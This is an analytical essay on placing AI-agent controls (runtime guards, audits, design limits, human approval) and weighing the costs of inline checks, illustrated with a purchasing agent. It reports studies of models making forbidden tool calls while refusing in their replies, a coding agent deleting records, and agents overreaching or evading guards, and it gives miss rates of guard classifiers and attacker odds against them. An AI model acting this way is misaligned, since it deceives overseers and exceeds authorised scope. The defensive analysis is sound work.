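Companies tend to write down requirements instead of questions. In *Beyond Task Success*, Koch and his co-author Joshua Wellbrock propose a test for deciding where each requirement belongs. It has four yes-or-no parts:

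- Observability ($O$): can a guard observe the event before the action or at the moment it happens?
- Decidability ($D$): is the rule clear enough for a program to apply without unacceptable ambiguity?
- Timeliness ($T$): can the guard intervene early enough to reduce the risk without defeating the task?
- Attestability ($A$): if enforcement is imperfect, can someone still reconstruct the evidence from logs, traces or signatures?

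Two formulas then place a requirement $r$:

$$\text{runtime candidate}(r) \Leftarrow O(r) \land D(r) \land T(r)$$

$$\text{assurance-first}(r) \Leftarrow A(r) \land \neg\,\bigl(O(r) \land D(r) \land T(r)\bigr)$$

A requirement is a candidate for runtime enforcement if it is observable, decidable and timely. If it fails any of these tests but people can reconstruct the evidence, it belongs mainly in a later audit.

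There are two further classes. A requirement belongs at design time if nobody can observe the relevant event at runtime or reconstruct it afterwards. For example, the company may require that its model provider never trains on confidential quotes. It can't see whether the provider does, so it has to choose one it trusts and put the promise in the contract. A requirement depends on human judgement if people disagree about what it means or its meaning varies too much with context.

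Koch and Wellbrock argue that a rule with low decidability or timeliness is often in the wrong place, so making the guard stricter won't fix it.

The test has gaps, though. A requirement with a disputed meaning and good records fits two classes, audit and human judgement, and no class covers trials before release. Suppose the company requires that the agent order the wrong quantity less than once in 1,000 orders. A guard can't measure a rate from a single order, but the company could calculate it later from the order records, so the requirement falls under audit in the second formula. The company would then learn the rate from real mistakes, when it could have estimated it from trials before launch.

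### Reversibility, judgement and stakes

The longer rubric in Koch's own paper adds two considerations that the four-part test leaves out or only implies. The first is whether people can easily undo a mistake. Runtime enforcement is more urgent when they can't, whereas an auditor can deal with correctable mistakes later. The second is how much social or ethical judgement the decision takes. A guard can compare a total with a limit, but it shouldn't decide whether a long-standing supplier deserves a second chance after a late delivery.

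Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* uses three criteria to judge how much an agent needs automated monitoring that can halt it or call in a person while it acts. Partnership on AI is a non-profit that works with companies, academics and civil society groups. Affordances, in the last row, are what an agent's architecture lets it do.

| Criterion | Greater need | Smaller need |
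|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Access to sensitive personal or financial data; effects on health or safety; changes to critical code | Scheduling; summaries; text for websites |
| Reversibility | Financial transactions; deletions; sent messages | Work in a sandbox; actions through outside services that sometimes allow reversal |
| Affordances | Free choice and combination of tools; memory that lasts across sessions | Fixed tools and workflows; more limited memory |

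By these criteria, the purchasing agent needs a lot of monitoring because it spends money, writes to suppliers and keeps notes from one task to the next. If the company only let it draft orders for a human buyer to send, it would need much less monitoring, even with the same model.

An agent may need a runtime check that no guard can provide. Suppose the agent can pay a supplier to settle a dispute. The payment is hard to recover, so by Partnership on AI's criteria the agent needs a check before it pays. But a rule that settlements must be reasonable fails the decidability test, because applying it takes judgement. The company should then require a person's approval or remove the agent's power to settle disputes.

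None of these proposals has experimental support yet. Koch says that his method still needs testing on real deployments. *Beyond Task Success* reports no new experiments and does not check whether two people who apply its test to the same requirement would agree. It predicts that requirements which pass the first three parts of the test will gain more from runtime enforcement than from instructions in a prompt, and a study could check that. For now, the test is best used as a checklist. If two managers disagree about a rule, it can help them find out whether they disagree about what the guard can see or about what the rule means.

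### Five purchasing requirements

Koch first rewrites each requirement as seven items: who acts, the type of action, what it affects, the condition, the possible decisions, the evidence to keep, and the person or department responsible. Under the rule on approved vendors, the agent may create a purchase order, which affects a vendor record, only if the vendor is on the approved list. The guard allows or denies the order and keeps a signed record, and the purchasing department is responsible.

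The next table combines his ratings with the placements in *Beyond Task Success*.

| Requirement | Suitability for runtime enforcement | Placement |
|---|---|---|
| Only approved vendors may receive orders | High | Runtime, after the design has restricted the vendor directory |
| A human must approve any purchase above 5,000 euros | High | Runtime, with later audit of the approvals |
| The agent may access only the systems it needs for purchasing | High to medium | Design-time, with runtime authorisation for particular tools |
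| Supplier ranking should remain fair, explainable and contestable | Low | Human judgement, with periodic audit |
| Every action that changes something must be attributable and replayable | Medium to high | Recorded at runtime, judged in later audit |

The access rule passes all three parts of the runtime test, since a guard could check each attempt to open a system against a list. It is still better to enforce the rule mainly through credentials, so that most unauthorized attempts fail without a guard. The test shows only whether a guard could apply a rule, so the company also has to ask whether a design change would make the guard unnecessary.

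The guard has to apply the approval rule at the right moment, because a case can change after it is approved. Suppose a manager approves the office chairs on Monday at 6,200 euros, and by Thursday the price has risen to 7,400. The approval is genuine and the agent still has permission to place orders, but the manager didn't approve the purchase at the new price. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) therefore has a controller compare the approval record with the current case just before the action is executed. Koch and Wellbrock describe a similar failure, in which an agent relies on an outdated vendor record and sends a valid-looking order to a supplier that isn't approved.

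Fair supplier ranking fails mainly on decidability. The guard can observe a ranking before the agent orders anything, and the company can keep the quotes and the ranking for an auditor. But one of Koch's seven items is the condition, and nobody can fill it in without first deciding what "fair" means. For example, a small supplier may deliver two days later because it has only one van. One buyer would rank it lower for that, while another would say that the company had promised to give small businesses a chance.

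The company could make the rule decidable by requiring that suppliers with the same price and delivery record be ranked no more than one place apart. That rule would be worth auditing, but it covers only part of fairness and would not protect a small supplier with slightly slower deliveries. If it compared rankings across separate runs, a guard watching one run could not enforce it. A supplier can contest a ranking only if it can complain to somebody with the authority to change it.

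### Questions that cross agents or steps

Suppose three departments each have a purchasing agent, and on the same day each agent orders chairs for 4,900 euros from the same supplier. Each agent has its own guard, which records a seven-day total of 4,900 euros. The company still wants to know whether an order may proceed now, so runtime is still the right mode. But the rule is observable only if one guard has access to all three agents' orders. With a shared total, the second order would need a manager's approval.

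Brömme proposes monitoring the whole process, including messages between agents, approvals and tool calls, because events that each look plausible may together create a problem. An investigator would need the three agents' messages to answer the forensic question of whether they were coordinating. The guard can stop the orders without knowing whether they were, so a limit on total spending is much easier to enforce than a ban on collusion.

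A similar problem can arise with one agent over many steps. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, describes a coding agent that deleted 1,206 records of business executives on the ninth day of a project, although its user had written key limits in capital letters. Huang argues that people may approve 47 operations in a row without approving the outcome. One remedy he discusses is to have the user approve the end result before work starts. A manager could approve "40 chairs from one supplier, at most 6,500 euros in total", and a guard could compare every order with that. If the instruction were "furnish the new office", the guard would have very little to compare the orders with.

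### "Is the agent aligned?"

An agent is aligned, roughly, if it pursues the goals its developers and users intend. No single check can establish this, because there is no one event to observe and people disagree about exactly what counts as alignment.

The company has to replace the question with questions it can answer. Can the agent pay anyone without approval? When a guard blocks it in trials, how often does it look for a way around the guard instead of asking for help? Does the payment it is about to make match the request? If it has evaded a rule, did it misunderstand the rule or disregard it? Has it evaded rules more often since the last model update?

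Good answers to all five questions would still leave some doubt. The agent may have recognised the trials as tests, and nobody knows how it would behave in situations that have never come up. Koch warns that turning a broad objective into a specific control may reduce it to a misleading rule of thumb, which could easily happen with alignment. It is safer for the company to report "three evasions in 2,000 trials" than to combine several such results and call the agent aligned.

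### An answer needed now and in court

The question "Did a manager approve this order?" may need to be answered twice. The guard needs an answer within about a second, and if the supplier sues, a court may need an answer two years later. The company therefore needs both a runtime check and a forensic check. Both depend on the same record, which has to name the manager who approved the order.

The guard and the court also need different amounts of evidence. If the approval system is down, the guard should hold a payment of 48,000 euros, because an hour's delay does little harm and the money may be hard to get back. A court would need much better evidence before concluding that nobody had approved the payment.

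Brömme's scheme suits this situation because it records the strength of the evidence separately from the possible damage. A later finding can replace an earlier one without deleting it, so the guard's note that it found no approval stays on file after an investigator learns that the manager approved the payment by phone. Each finding also refers to the version of the rule in force at the time, so an investigator would not judge a March order by a spending limit that the company introduced in June.

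### When nobody knows the question yet

The company can't choose a mode for a question nobody has thought of. Nobody asked whether the agent understood pack sizes until 400 toner cartridges arrived. Srikumar and Nguyen object to relying on sandboxes and other limits for a similar reason. They argue that relying on them assumes people can predict failures, and that monitoring exists for the failures people can't predict.

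Broad records are the best answer to this objection, because an investigator can use old records to answer a new question, but they cost money. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a bank whose agents check new clients' identities and credit histories. Keeping every model call, reasoning step and tool call would become impractical, and several companies hold parts of the data without sharing them. The bank should instead choose a sensible level of detail.

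A single purchasing agent is much easier to record. If the company kept 100 kilobytes of context for each of its 10,000 daily actions, a year's records would total about 365 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. If it had to save space, it should keep what it couldn't recreate later, such as the supplier's page as the agent saw it. It could leave out copies of its own price lists if it stored the old versions elsewhere.

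Srikumar and Nguyen are a little too critical of design limits. The company can withhold the payroll password without predicting how the agent might misuse it, and doing so also makes unforeseen misuse of the payroll much less likely.

Continuous checks can also help with unforeseen problems if some of the checks are broad. An analyst who tracks the number of orders a day and each supplier's share of spending may notice a change they hadn't predicted. They can then ask the forensic question of what caused it.

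### Checks that the law requires

The law may require a company to carry out a check even if the company has no question of its own for the check to answer. The clearest example is the European Union's AI Act. Most of these duties apply to high-risk AI systems, which include systems for recruitment, credit assessment, education and critical infrastructure, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). An agent that buys toner probably isn't high-risk, but an agent that shortlists job applicants would be.

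| Duty for high-risk systems | Mode | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity assessment before the system goes on the market | Design-time and pre-deployment | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Automatic logging | Records made at runtime, for forensic and continuous checks | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Human oversight during use | Runtime, with preparation at design time | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
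| Post-market monitoring | Continuous | 2 August 2026 |
| Reports of serious incidents | Forensic | 2 August 2026 |

The later dates come from the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026. Its preamble, in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), attributes the delay partly to technical standards and national assessment arrangements that were not ready. The amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* sets December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Provisions without a special date keep the general date of 2 August 2026, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows.

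The duties to monitor systems and report incidents already formally apply, but they will probably have little practical effect before December 2027. They concern high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk have been postponed.

#### Incident reports

The reporting rule, *Article 73*, requires a provider to report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a causal link, or the reasonable likelihood of a link, between its system and the incident. The report is due within 15 days after the provider learns of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A first report may be incomplete. The European Commission has published draft guidance and a template for these reports.

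The deadline runs from the day the provider becomes aware of the incident, so it does not by itself make providers detect incidents sooner. A provider that takes three months to notice a problem still has up to 15 days after that to report it.

The provider must also investigate, and it must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. If a recruitment agent is found to have rejected every applicant over 50, for example, the provider may want to replace the model immediately, but that could destroy the evidence. Suspending the agent would stop the harm and preserve the old version for investigators.

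#### How much choice the law leaves

Lawyers and developers disagree about how closely people must oversee an agent. In *Article 14 at runtime*, Sirkkavaara (2026) argues that the Act's article on human oversight requires a recorded decision for every consequential action. He has an interest in this reading because he promotes an open-source tool that produces such records. He also concedes that the Act prescribes no technical architecture.

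Remy Wehrung replied that if an agent can read, export and delete data, someone should first ask why it received all three permissions. That is a question for design time, while Sirkkavaara's is for runtime, and the two men eventually agreed that oversight needs both. Huang notes that the article never specifies at what level oversight must operate, so a company still has to decide whether its staff should review actions, trajectories or outcomes.

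Elsewhere the law leaves the choice of mode quite open. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent, including some systems not intended for that purpose if they lack adequate safeguards. The preamble in the Official Journal of the European Union mentions possible safeguards such as training a model to refuse, runtime guardrails on prompts, and channels for reporting misuse. Providers also no longer have to follow a Commission template for their monitoring plans, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), so they can choose more freely what to monitor.

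Meeting the legal duties can leave important questions unanswered. Legal 500 explains that a high-risk system already in service on the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, with separate terms for public authorities. A recruitment agent with an unchanged design could therefore drift for years as the applicants change, without ever coming under the rules. The company using it would still need to know whether its old test results apply.

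### Does every requirement need every mode?

Partnership on AI argues that companies must layer their controls because no single control can catch every problem. If companies took this to its limit, they would apply all five modes to every requirement, and matching modes to questions would have little point.

How much another check adds depends on whether it misses the same harmful actions as the others. Let $s$ be the share that every check misses, and let $m$ be the chance that any one check misses one of the rest. If the checks are otherwise independent, $n$ of them together miss

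$$s + (1-s)\,m^n.$$

Suppose the purchasing agent takes 20 harmful actions a day and each check alone misses 10 percent of them. The table shows how many harmful actions get past all the checks each day, on average.

| Number of checks | No shared misses | Half of each check's misses shared | All misses shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.05 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 2 |

With three fully independent checks, about 7 harmful actions would get through in a year. If each check shares half its misses with the others, about 366 would get through, and adding a fourth or fifth check would hardly change that number.

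Checks in different modes can easily fail for the same reason. Suppose a fraudster has changed a supplier's bank details in the company's vendor directory. The reviewer who approved the design, the tester, the guard and the quarterly auditor all rely on that directory, so all four would accept a payment to the fraudster. Brömme makes the same point about evidence, noting that two distinct sources may not be independent, since the same person may control both or the same fault may affect both. Calling the supplier on the number from an old invoice would add more protection than a fifth check against the directory.

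Extra checks also get in the way of legitimate work. Out of 10,000 harmless actions a day, a guard that wrongly flags 1 percent will interrupt 100. Three such guards will interrupt nearly 300 if their errors are independent. Koch and Wellbrock give the example of a rule that blocks every supplier outside the catalogue, including one needed for a legitimate emergency purchase.

The company should therefore add a check only if someone can name a failure that the existing checks would miss. A monthly sample may be enough for missing cost codes. A change to a supplier's bank details justifies a limit on who can make the change, a phone call before the first payment and a record that nobody can alter unnoticed. Money sent to the wrong account would be hard to recover, and a fraudster who had stolen an employee's password would still have to get past the phone call.

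## Should every prompt be checked before the agent acts?

The phone call about a supplier's new bank details is worth making because somebody can name the fraud it would stop. A common demand in AI security takes the opposite approach: every prompt must pass a mandatory inline check before the agent may act, whatever the prompt asks for. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Visibility: some single prompt or action shows the harm.
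2. Recognition: a guard that examines that prompt or action can tell that it is harmful.
3. Timing: stopping the harm there is worth more than finding it later.
4. Cost: the gain exceeds the cost of checking everything.

A given kind of prompt or action is worth checking only if it meets all four conditions. Payments can meet them all, but most of an agent's other work fails at least one, usually the one about cost.

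### What a prompt shows

A guard that checked the request for 40 toner cartridges would have found nothing wrong, because the purchasing agent misread the price several steps later. Planted instructions can also reach the agent after the prompt has passed the check, for instance on a supplier's web page. And a guard can't tell from a request for office chairs that the agent will split the purchase into two orders.

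Some prompts show that a task is harmful. If an employee asks the agent to pay an invoice and says it is false, a guard can stop the task before it starts. But a company that checks only prompts will examine about 670 requests a day and none of the 10,000 actions that follow.

An agent's replies are also a poor guide to its actions. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models simulated tools and tried to persuade them to retrieve forbidden data, such as patient records. Sometimes a model made the forbidden tool call and then refused the request in its reply. This happened in 219 of about 4,500 runs even when the models were told to verify that each action was authorised. When the instructions encouraged tool use, 79 percent of GPT-5.2's refusals came with a forbidden call. A guard that read only the replies would have classed all these runs as safe.

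A guard on tool calls can work better. In the same experiment, blocking forbidden calls and removing personal data from tool output reduced the share of runs that leaked such data by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before, so the guard had to keep blocking them.

Even a tool call may not show its effects. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears out old files and rebuilds a program. A file in each project determines what the command deletes, so it removes temporary files in one project but the source code and its history in another. A guard that reads only the command can't distinguish the two cases.

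Wu and colleagues built 102 coding tasks in which a tool hid a harmful action, and gave each one a harmless twin with the same request and command. Without any approval step, 71.6 percent of the harmful tasks ended in damage. With auto mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code in which a language model approves commands, 62.7 percent did. (The researchers ran auto mode's classifier on an OpenAI model, so Anthropic's own version may do better or worse.)

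The researchers' own stricter approver, which read the whole conversation, cut the damage to 17.6 percent but blocked 61.8 percent of the harmless twins. When they first ran each command in a sealed environment and showed the approver what had changed, damage fell to 7.8 percent and false blocks to 1.0 percent.

The harm was therefore visible only in the effects. A company can rehearse a command on its own files in this way, but it can't rehearse an order to a real supplier, because the supplier would fill it. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that a malicious tool could detect the rehearsal and run harmlessly until it ended.

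### How often the guard is right

Auto mode is a useful test of the second premise because both its maker and outside researchers have measured its errors. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 real tool calls by the company's employees. It missed 17 percent of 52 real actions where Claude went beyond what the user wanted, and 5.7 percent of 1,000 invented attempts to send data to outsiders.

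The 17 percent miss rate comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate for such actions could be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed. Those may well be harder for the classifier to detect too.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. The same mistake could happen with the purchasing agent. If a manager writes "sort out the chairs", a guard has to determine whether that covers cancelling the existing contract.

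*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on this kind of ambiguity, using 128 prompts written so that the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or level of risk was not. Auto mode missed 81.0 percent of the actions that went too far, partly because it doesn't send edits to files inside the project to its classifier. Those edits made up 36.8 percent of the 253 actions. On the 160 actions it did judge, the classifier still missed 70.3 percent of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9 percent of the harmless ones.

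Auto mode was worst at detecting small overreach. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that it missed 94.4 percent of unauthorised actions when the task concerned a single object and 77.6 percent when it concerned the widest group. One payment to the wrong supplier is a single-object error.

Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, because they deliberately chose hard cases. They also tested the April 2026 version, and Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about the project it protects. After that change, the share of artificial attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 percent in tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company. The purchasing company can't tell from any of these rates how often a guard would be right about the company's own orders. It would have to measure that on orders with known answers.

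### Human approval

A person could approve each action instead. Claude Code used to ask for approval by default. Users approved 93 percent of its requests by Anthropic's earlier count and 97 percent by a later one. The company attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people who see many requests stop reading them. A high approval rate is weak evidence of fatigue, though, because a perfectly careful reviewer would still approve 99.99 percent of actions if one in 10,000 were harmful.

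An experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a practice environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

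The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent. Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session caught it about 17 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent for those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

Anthropic has an interest in this result because it sells Claude Code and published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers had no project of their own to protect, which may have made them careless. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17 to 5 percent comes from comparing different people. Anthropic also doesn't say how it decided when the command would appear. The command was clearly dangerous, which favors a classifier whose main weakness is ambiguous cases. Still, the gap is wide enough that these problems probably don't reverse it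 for routine approvals.

Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is less convincing. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and Anthropic advises them to review high-stakes changes by hand, so the manual sessions may have involved riskier work.

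Adding human review to the classifier would have helped very little in the experiment. The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, which would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. Checking each of the purchasing agent's actions for five seconds would take a person almost 14 hours a day.

People seem to consider larger decisions more carefully. Claude Code's users rejected 39 percent of the plans it showed them but only 3 percent of individual requests. They may have rejected the plans for reasons unrelated to safety. Even so, it is probably better for a manager to check a few plans and large payments than thousands of separate steps.

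### Stopping now or finding out later

Checking a prompt before the agent acts is worth more than checking later only if something becomes harder to repair in the meantime. Wu and colleagues tested YoloFS, a system that lets a coding agent run each command and then shows the agent what changed, so it can undo its mistakes. On tasks with hidden harm to local files, YoloFS cut the share that ended in damage from 71.6 to 35.3 percent.

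YoloFS didn't help on a broader set of 682 tasks, where 21.2 percent ended in harm, compared with 19.7 percent for an agent without any safeguard. Wu and colleagues explain that the agent can't take back a password it has already sent. The difference is small, but it doesn't suggest that undoing mistakes was enough.

It isn't always obvious which actions people can undo. Auto mode exempts file edits inside a project because version control keeps the old text. Ji and colleagues found that agents sometimes edited the files that record a system's state when the usual tool for changing that state was missing. A person can restore such a file, but another program may already have acted on the edited version.

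Blocking one of the purchasing agent's orders saves the company whatever it would lose by dealing with the order later. If the supplier takes back unopened toner for a 60-euro fee, blocking the 4,800-euro order saves 60 euros and some trouble. If the agent is about to send 4,800 euros to a fraudster, blocking the payment saves nearly all of it.

### Forty false alarms for one catch

Suppose one of the purchasing agent's 10,000 daily actions is harmful, and a guard with auto mode's published error rates checks them all. It will catch the harmful action with a probability of 0.83. It will also flag 0.4 percent of the 9,999 harmless ones:

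$$9{,}999 \times 0.004 \approx 40.$$

The company gets about 40 false alarms for 0.83 expected catches, so about one alarm in 49 is real. That proportion depends heavily on how often harmful actions occur (the base rate).

| Harmful actions in 10,000 | Expected catches | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 40 | 2% |
| 20 | 16.6 | 40 | 29% |
| 100 | 83 | 40 | 68% |

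Whether forty false alarms are a problem depends on who handles them. In Claude Code, the agent is told why its action was refused and usually finds another way, so Anthropic counts a false alarm as one retry. If each alarm went to a manager who needed three minutes to clear it, the company would spend two hours a day to stop less than one harmful action.

Even at a low error rate, false alarms also add up over a long session. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If the purchasing agent worked in one long session under that rule, false alarms alone would reach the 20-block limit in about half a day.

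### When a check pays for itself

The company can weigh the catches against the false alarms for each kind of action. It needs six quantities:

- $p$ is the probability that an action of this kind is harmful.
- $r$ is the share of harmful actions that the guard catches, or one minus its false-negative rate.
- $H$ is the loss that the company avoids by stopping a harmful action now instead of finding it later.
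- $c$ is the cost of one check, including the delay.
- $f$ is the guard's false-positive rate.
- $b$ is the cost of one false alarm.

Without an inline check, the expected avoidable loss per action is $pH$. With one, the company pays $c$ every time, still loses $H$ when the guard misses a harmful action, and loses $b$ when the guard flags a harmless one. The check is worthwhile if

$$c + p(1-r)H + (1-p)fb < pH,$$

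which simplifies to

$$p\,r\,H > c + (1-p)\,f\,b.$$

The left side is what the check saves on average, and the right side is what it costs.

W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician, proposed a simpler version for factories in his book *Out of the Crisis* (1986). As Michel Baudin's blog (2017) explains, Deming compared the cost of inspecting one part with the cost of letting a defective one through. If the inspector never makes a mistake, $r = 1$ and $f = 0$, and the rule above becomes his:

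$$p > \frac{c}{H}.$$

SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* describes an all-or-none rule, under which a factory in certain conditions does best to inspect either every part or none. If each part is equally likely to be defective, every inspection has the same expected gain or loss, so inspecting half the parts halves the total gain or loss. The rule assumes that the defect rate is known and steady. A company that doesn't know how often its agent goes wrong still needs to review a sample to find out.

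An agent's actions vary much more than parts made by one machine, so the table applies the rule separately to reading a supplier's price file and to sending a payment. The error rates are those published for auto mode. The other figures, including the cost of 0.2 cents per check, are invented.

| | Reading a price file | Sending a payment |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm, $p$ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
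| Loss avoided, $H$ | 10 euros | 5,000 euros |
| Cost of a false alarm, $b$ | 0.50 euros | 20 euros |
| Average saving, $prH$ | 0.008 cents | 41.5 cents |
| Average cost, $c + (1-p)fb$ | 0.4 cents | 8.2 cents |
| Check inline? | No | Yes |

Checking the file costs almost 50 times what it saves. It saves little because a guard can still stop any payment the agent tries to make because of text planted in the file. Checking the payment saves about five times what it costs, even though a false alarm now takes up a manager's time.

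Whether to check every payment depends on the guard. At the error rates Ji and colleagues measured for the classifier on ambiguous tasks, the average saving falls to 15 cents and the average cost rises to more than 6 euros. The guard would hold nearly a third of legitimate payments. The company would then do better with a program that compares each account number with a verified list, because that check has a definite answer.

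The estimate of $p$ is the least reliable number here, since nobody has a long record of an agent's harmful payments. The rule also uses averages, so it undervalues protection against a loss that would close the company. A manager could reasonably pay more than the average saving to prevent such a loss.

### Checking selectively

Auto mode already leaves much of an agent's work unchecked. It sorts actions into three tiers and sends only one tier to the classifier.

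| Tier | Actions in Claude Code | Classifier? | Nearest equivalent for the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading and searching files; actions that the user's own rules allow | No | Reading quotes |
| 2 | Editing files inside the project | No | Changing a draft order |
| 3 | Shell commands, web requests, outside tools, changes to files elsewhere | Yes | Sending an order or payment |

A user's rule can't exempt every action from the classifier's check. When auto mode starts, it suspends rules that would let the agent run almost any code, because they would let the most dangerous commands run unchecked by the classifier.

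In the third tier, the classifier works in two stages. A quick first stage outputs only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower second stage reasons about the same material before deciding. Of 10,000 harmless actions, the first stage would flag about 850, and the second would clear all but 40. The second stage also clears some harmful actions by mistake, which raises the share missed from 6.6 to 17 percent in Anthropic's 52 real cases.

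*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard against prompt injection that uses its most resource-intensive part even less. The guard records where each value in an action came from: the user's prompt, a trusted source, or an untrusted one such as an email. If a user asks the purchasing agent to pay the bill in a certain file, and the file contains a new account number, the guard records that the number came from the file and not from the user's prompt.

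1. A small classifier compares the action with patterns from earlier runs. It can allow the action, block it or leave it undecided. Here the account number comes from an untrusted file, so it leaves the payment undecided.
2. A list of values from earlier harmless runs might settle the matter, but this account number isn't on it.
3. A language model acts as judge. It reads the user's request and the relevant part of the file, then decides whether the user asked for this payment.

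In tests on 5,380 recorded runs, only 3.1 percent of decisions about actions reached the judge. The average delay was 0.073 seconds per run, compared with 2.40 seconds when the judge examined every action. Waiting for such a judge before each of its 10,000 daily actions would delay the purchasing agent by more than three hours a day, compared with about six minutes if only 3.1 percent of them reached the judge.

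The saving came with little loss of accuracy. The full system allowed 96.4 percent of harmless runs and blocked 96.8 percent of attacks, while the judge alone allowed 98.0 percent and blocked 95.4 percent. These figures apply to work that resembles the earlier runs. On tasks that differed from those runs, the system allowed only 64.4 percent of harmless runs, so a company whose agent takes on new work should expect many more false alarms until it retrains the classifier. Sequeira and colleagues also concede that the judge may approve a fake invoice that looks exactly like a real one.

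A company can use a policy to decide which actions get a burdensome check. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue in *Designing for Doubt* that the policy should define high-impact actions for each tool, instead of leaving the model to guess them from the wording of a request. In their preliminary tests with 144 scenarios, guards built this way blocked 87.5 to 91 percent of hazardous actions and left 75 to 92 percent of authorised work usable. Losing a quarter of authorised work would be hard to accept if every action were checked, but it may be tolerable for payments.

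Some users of auto mode have set up similar arrangements themselves. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a marketing article for Anthropic, describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who goes back to approving each step when he works on live infrastructure. Other users require their own approval before Claude sends messages to colleagues. These favourable customer stories show that selective checking is practical, but they don't measure how well it works.

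### The case for checking everything

Unlike universal checking, selective checking requires someone to decide correctly which actions don't need a check. That decision went wrong for the file edits in the study by Ji and colleagues. A guard that examined every action would have had a chance to catch them.

Some guards are also so fast that there is little reason to skip any prompt. Fixed rules can take millionths of a second to apply. If $c$ is almost zero and the guard rarely raises a false alarm, even a very small probability of harm justifies the check.

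Universal checking is even more attractive when there is an attacker, because $p$ is then no longer fixed for each kind of action. If the company guards payments but not changes to its vendor directory, a fraudster will target the directory. The company therefore can't safely leave a route unchecked just because it caused no harm last year.

Checking every prompt won't by itself stop a persistent attacker. If each attempt has a 17 percent chance of getting past the guard and the attempts are independent, at least one of ten will succeed 84 percent of the time. If the guard halts the agent after three blocks in a row, the attacker's chance falls to 43 percent. A reviewer who sampled 2 percent of actions after they happened would almost never interrupt such an attack in time.

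Sometimes a model can do serious harm with a single answer. If it gives someone working instructions for a chemical weapon, the disclosure can't be undone, and the harm doesn't depend on a later tool call that a guard could check. The problem is visible in the exchange itself, the possible loss is enormous, and people who want such instructions will look for any unguarded route. All four premises can hold here, so it makes sense to screen every exchange with a model that could provide such instructions.

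The spread of auto mode suggests that automatic approval is practical on a large scale. Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans from 14 August 2026, and in October announced the same for most of its Claude apps. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), scheduled tasks in the cloud also start in auto mode where it is available, so a classifier rather than a person approves their actions. But widespread use mainly shows that users can tolerate the interruptions, and is much weaker evidence that the classifier prevents harm.

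Anthropic's most striking security result has a similar limit. Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Without auto mode, an average of only 0.09 percent succeeded against the newest Claude models, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent. The testers also developed the attacks against an older model, not against auto mode. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, welcomed the result but wanted more independent confirmation.

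### Cheap filters and costly gates

The arguments for checking everything support a quick universal filter much better than a slow universal gate. A filter examines every prompt or action, lets most through and sends the suspicious ones to a better check. A gate holds every prompt or action until it has had the full check, whether that is a large model, a rehearsal or a person.

Anthropic has moved towards closely screening only the exchanges that look suspicious. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), separate classifiers examined every prompt and answer, which added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The newer system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) starts with a linear probe, a simple calculation on numbers the model already produces while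 writing its answer. Only exchanges flagged at this stage go to heavier classifiers. Srikumar and Nguyen put the added cost of the newer system at about 1 percent.

By comparison, the rehearsal that Wu and colleagues propose typically takes 3.2 seconds for the approver's decision and another half a second for the sandbox. A coding agent that ran 10,000 commands would spend roughly ten hours waiting. The delay may be worthwhile before a command that could delete a database, but not before one that lists the files in a folder.

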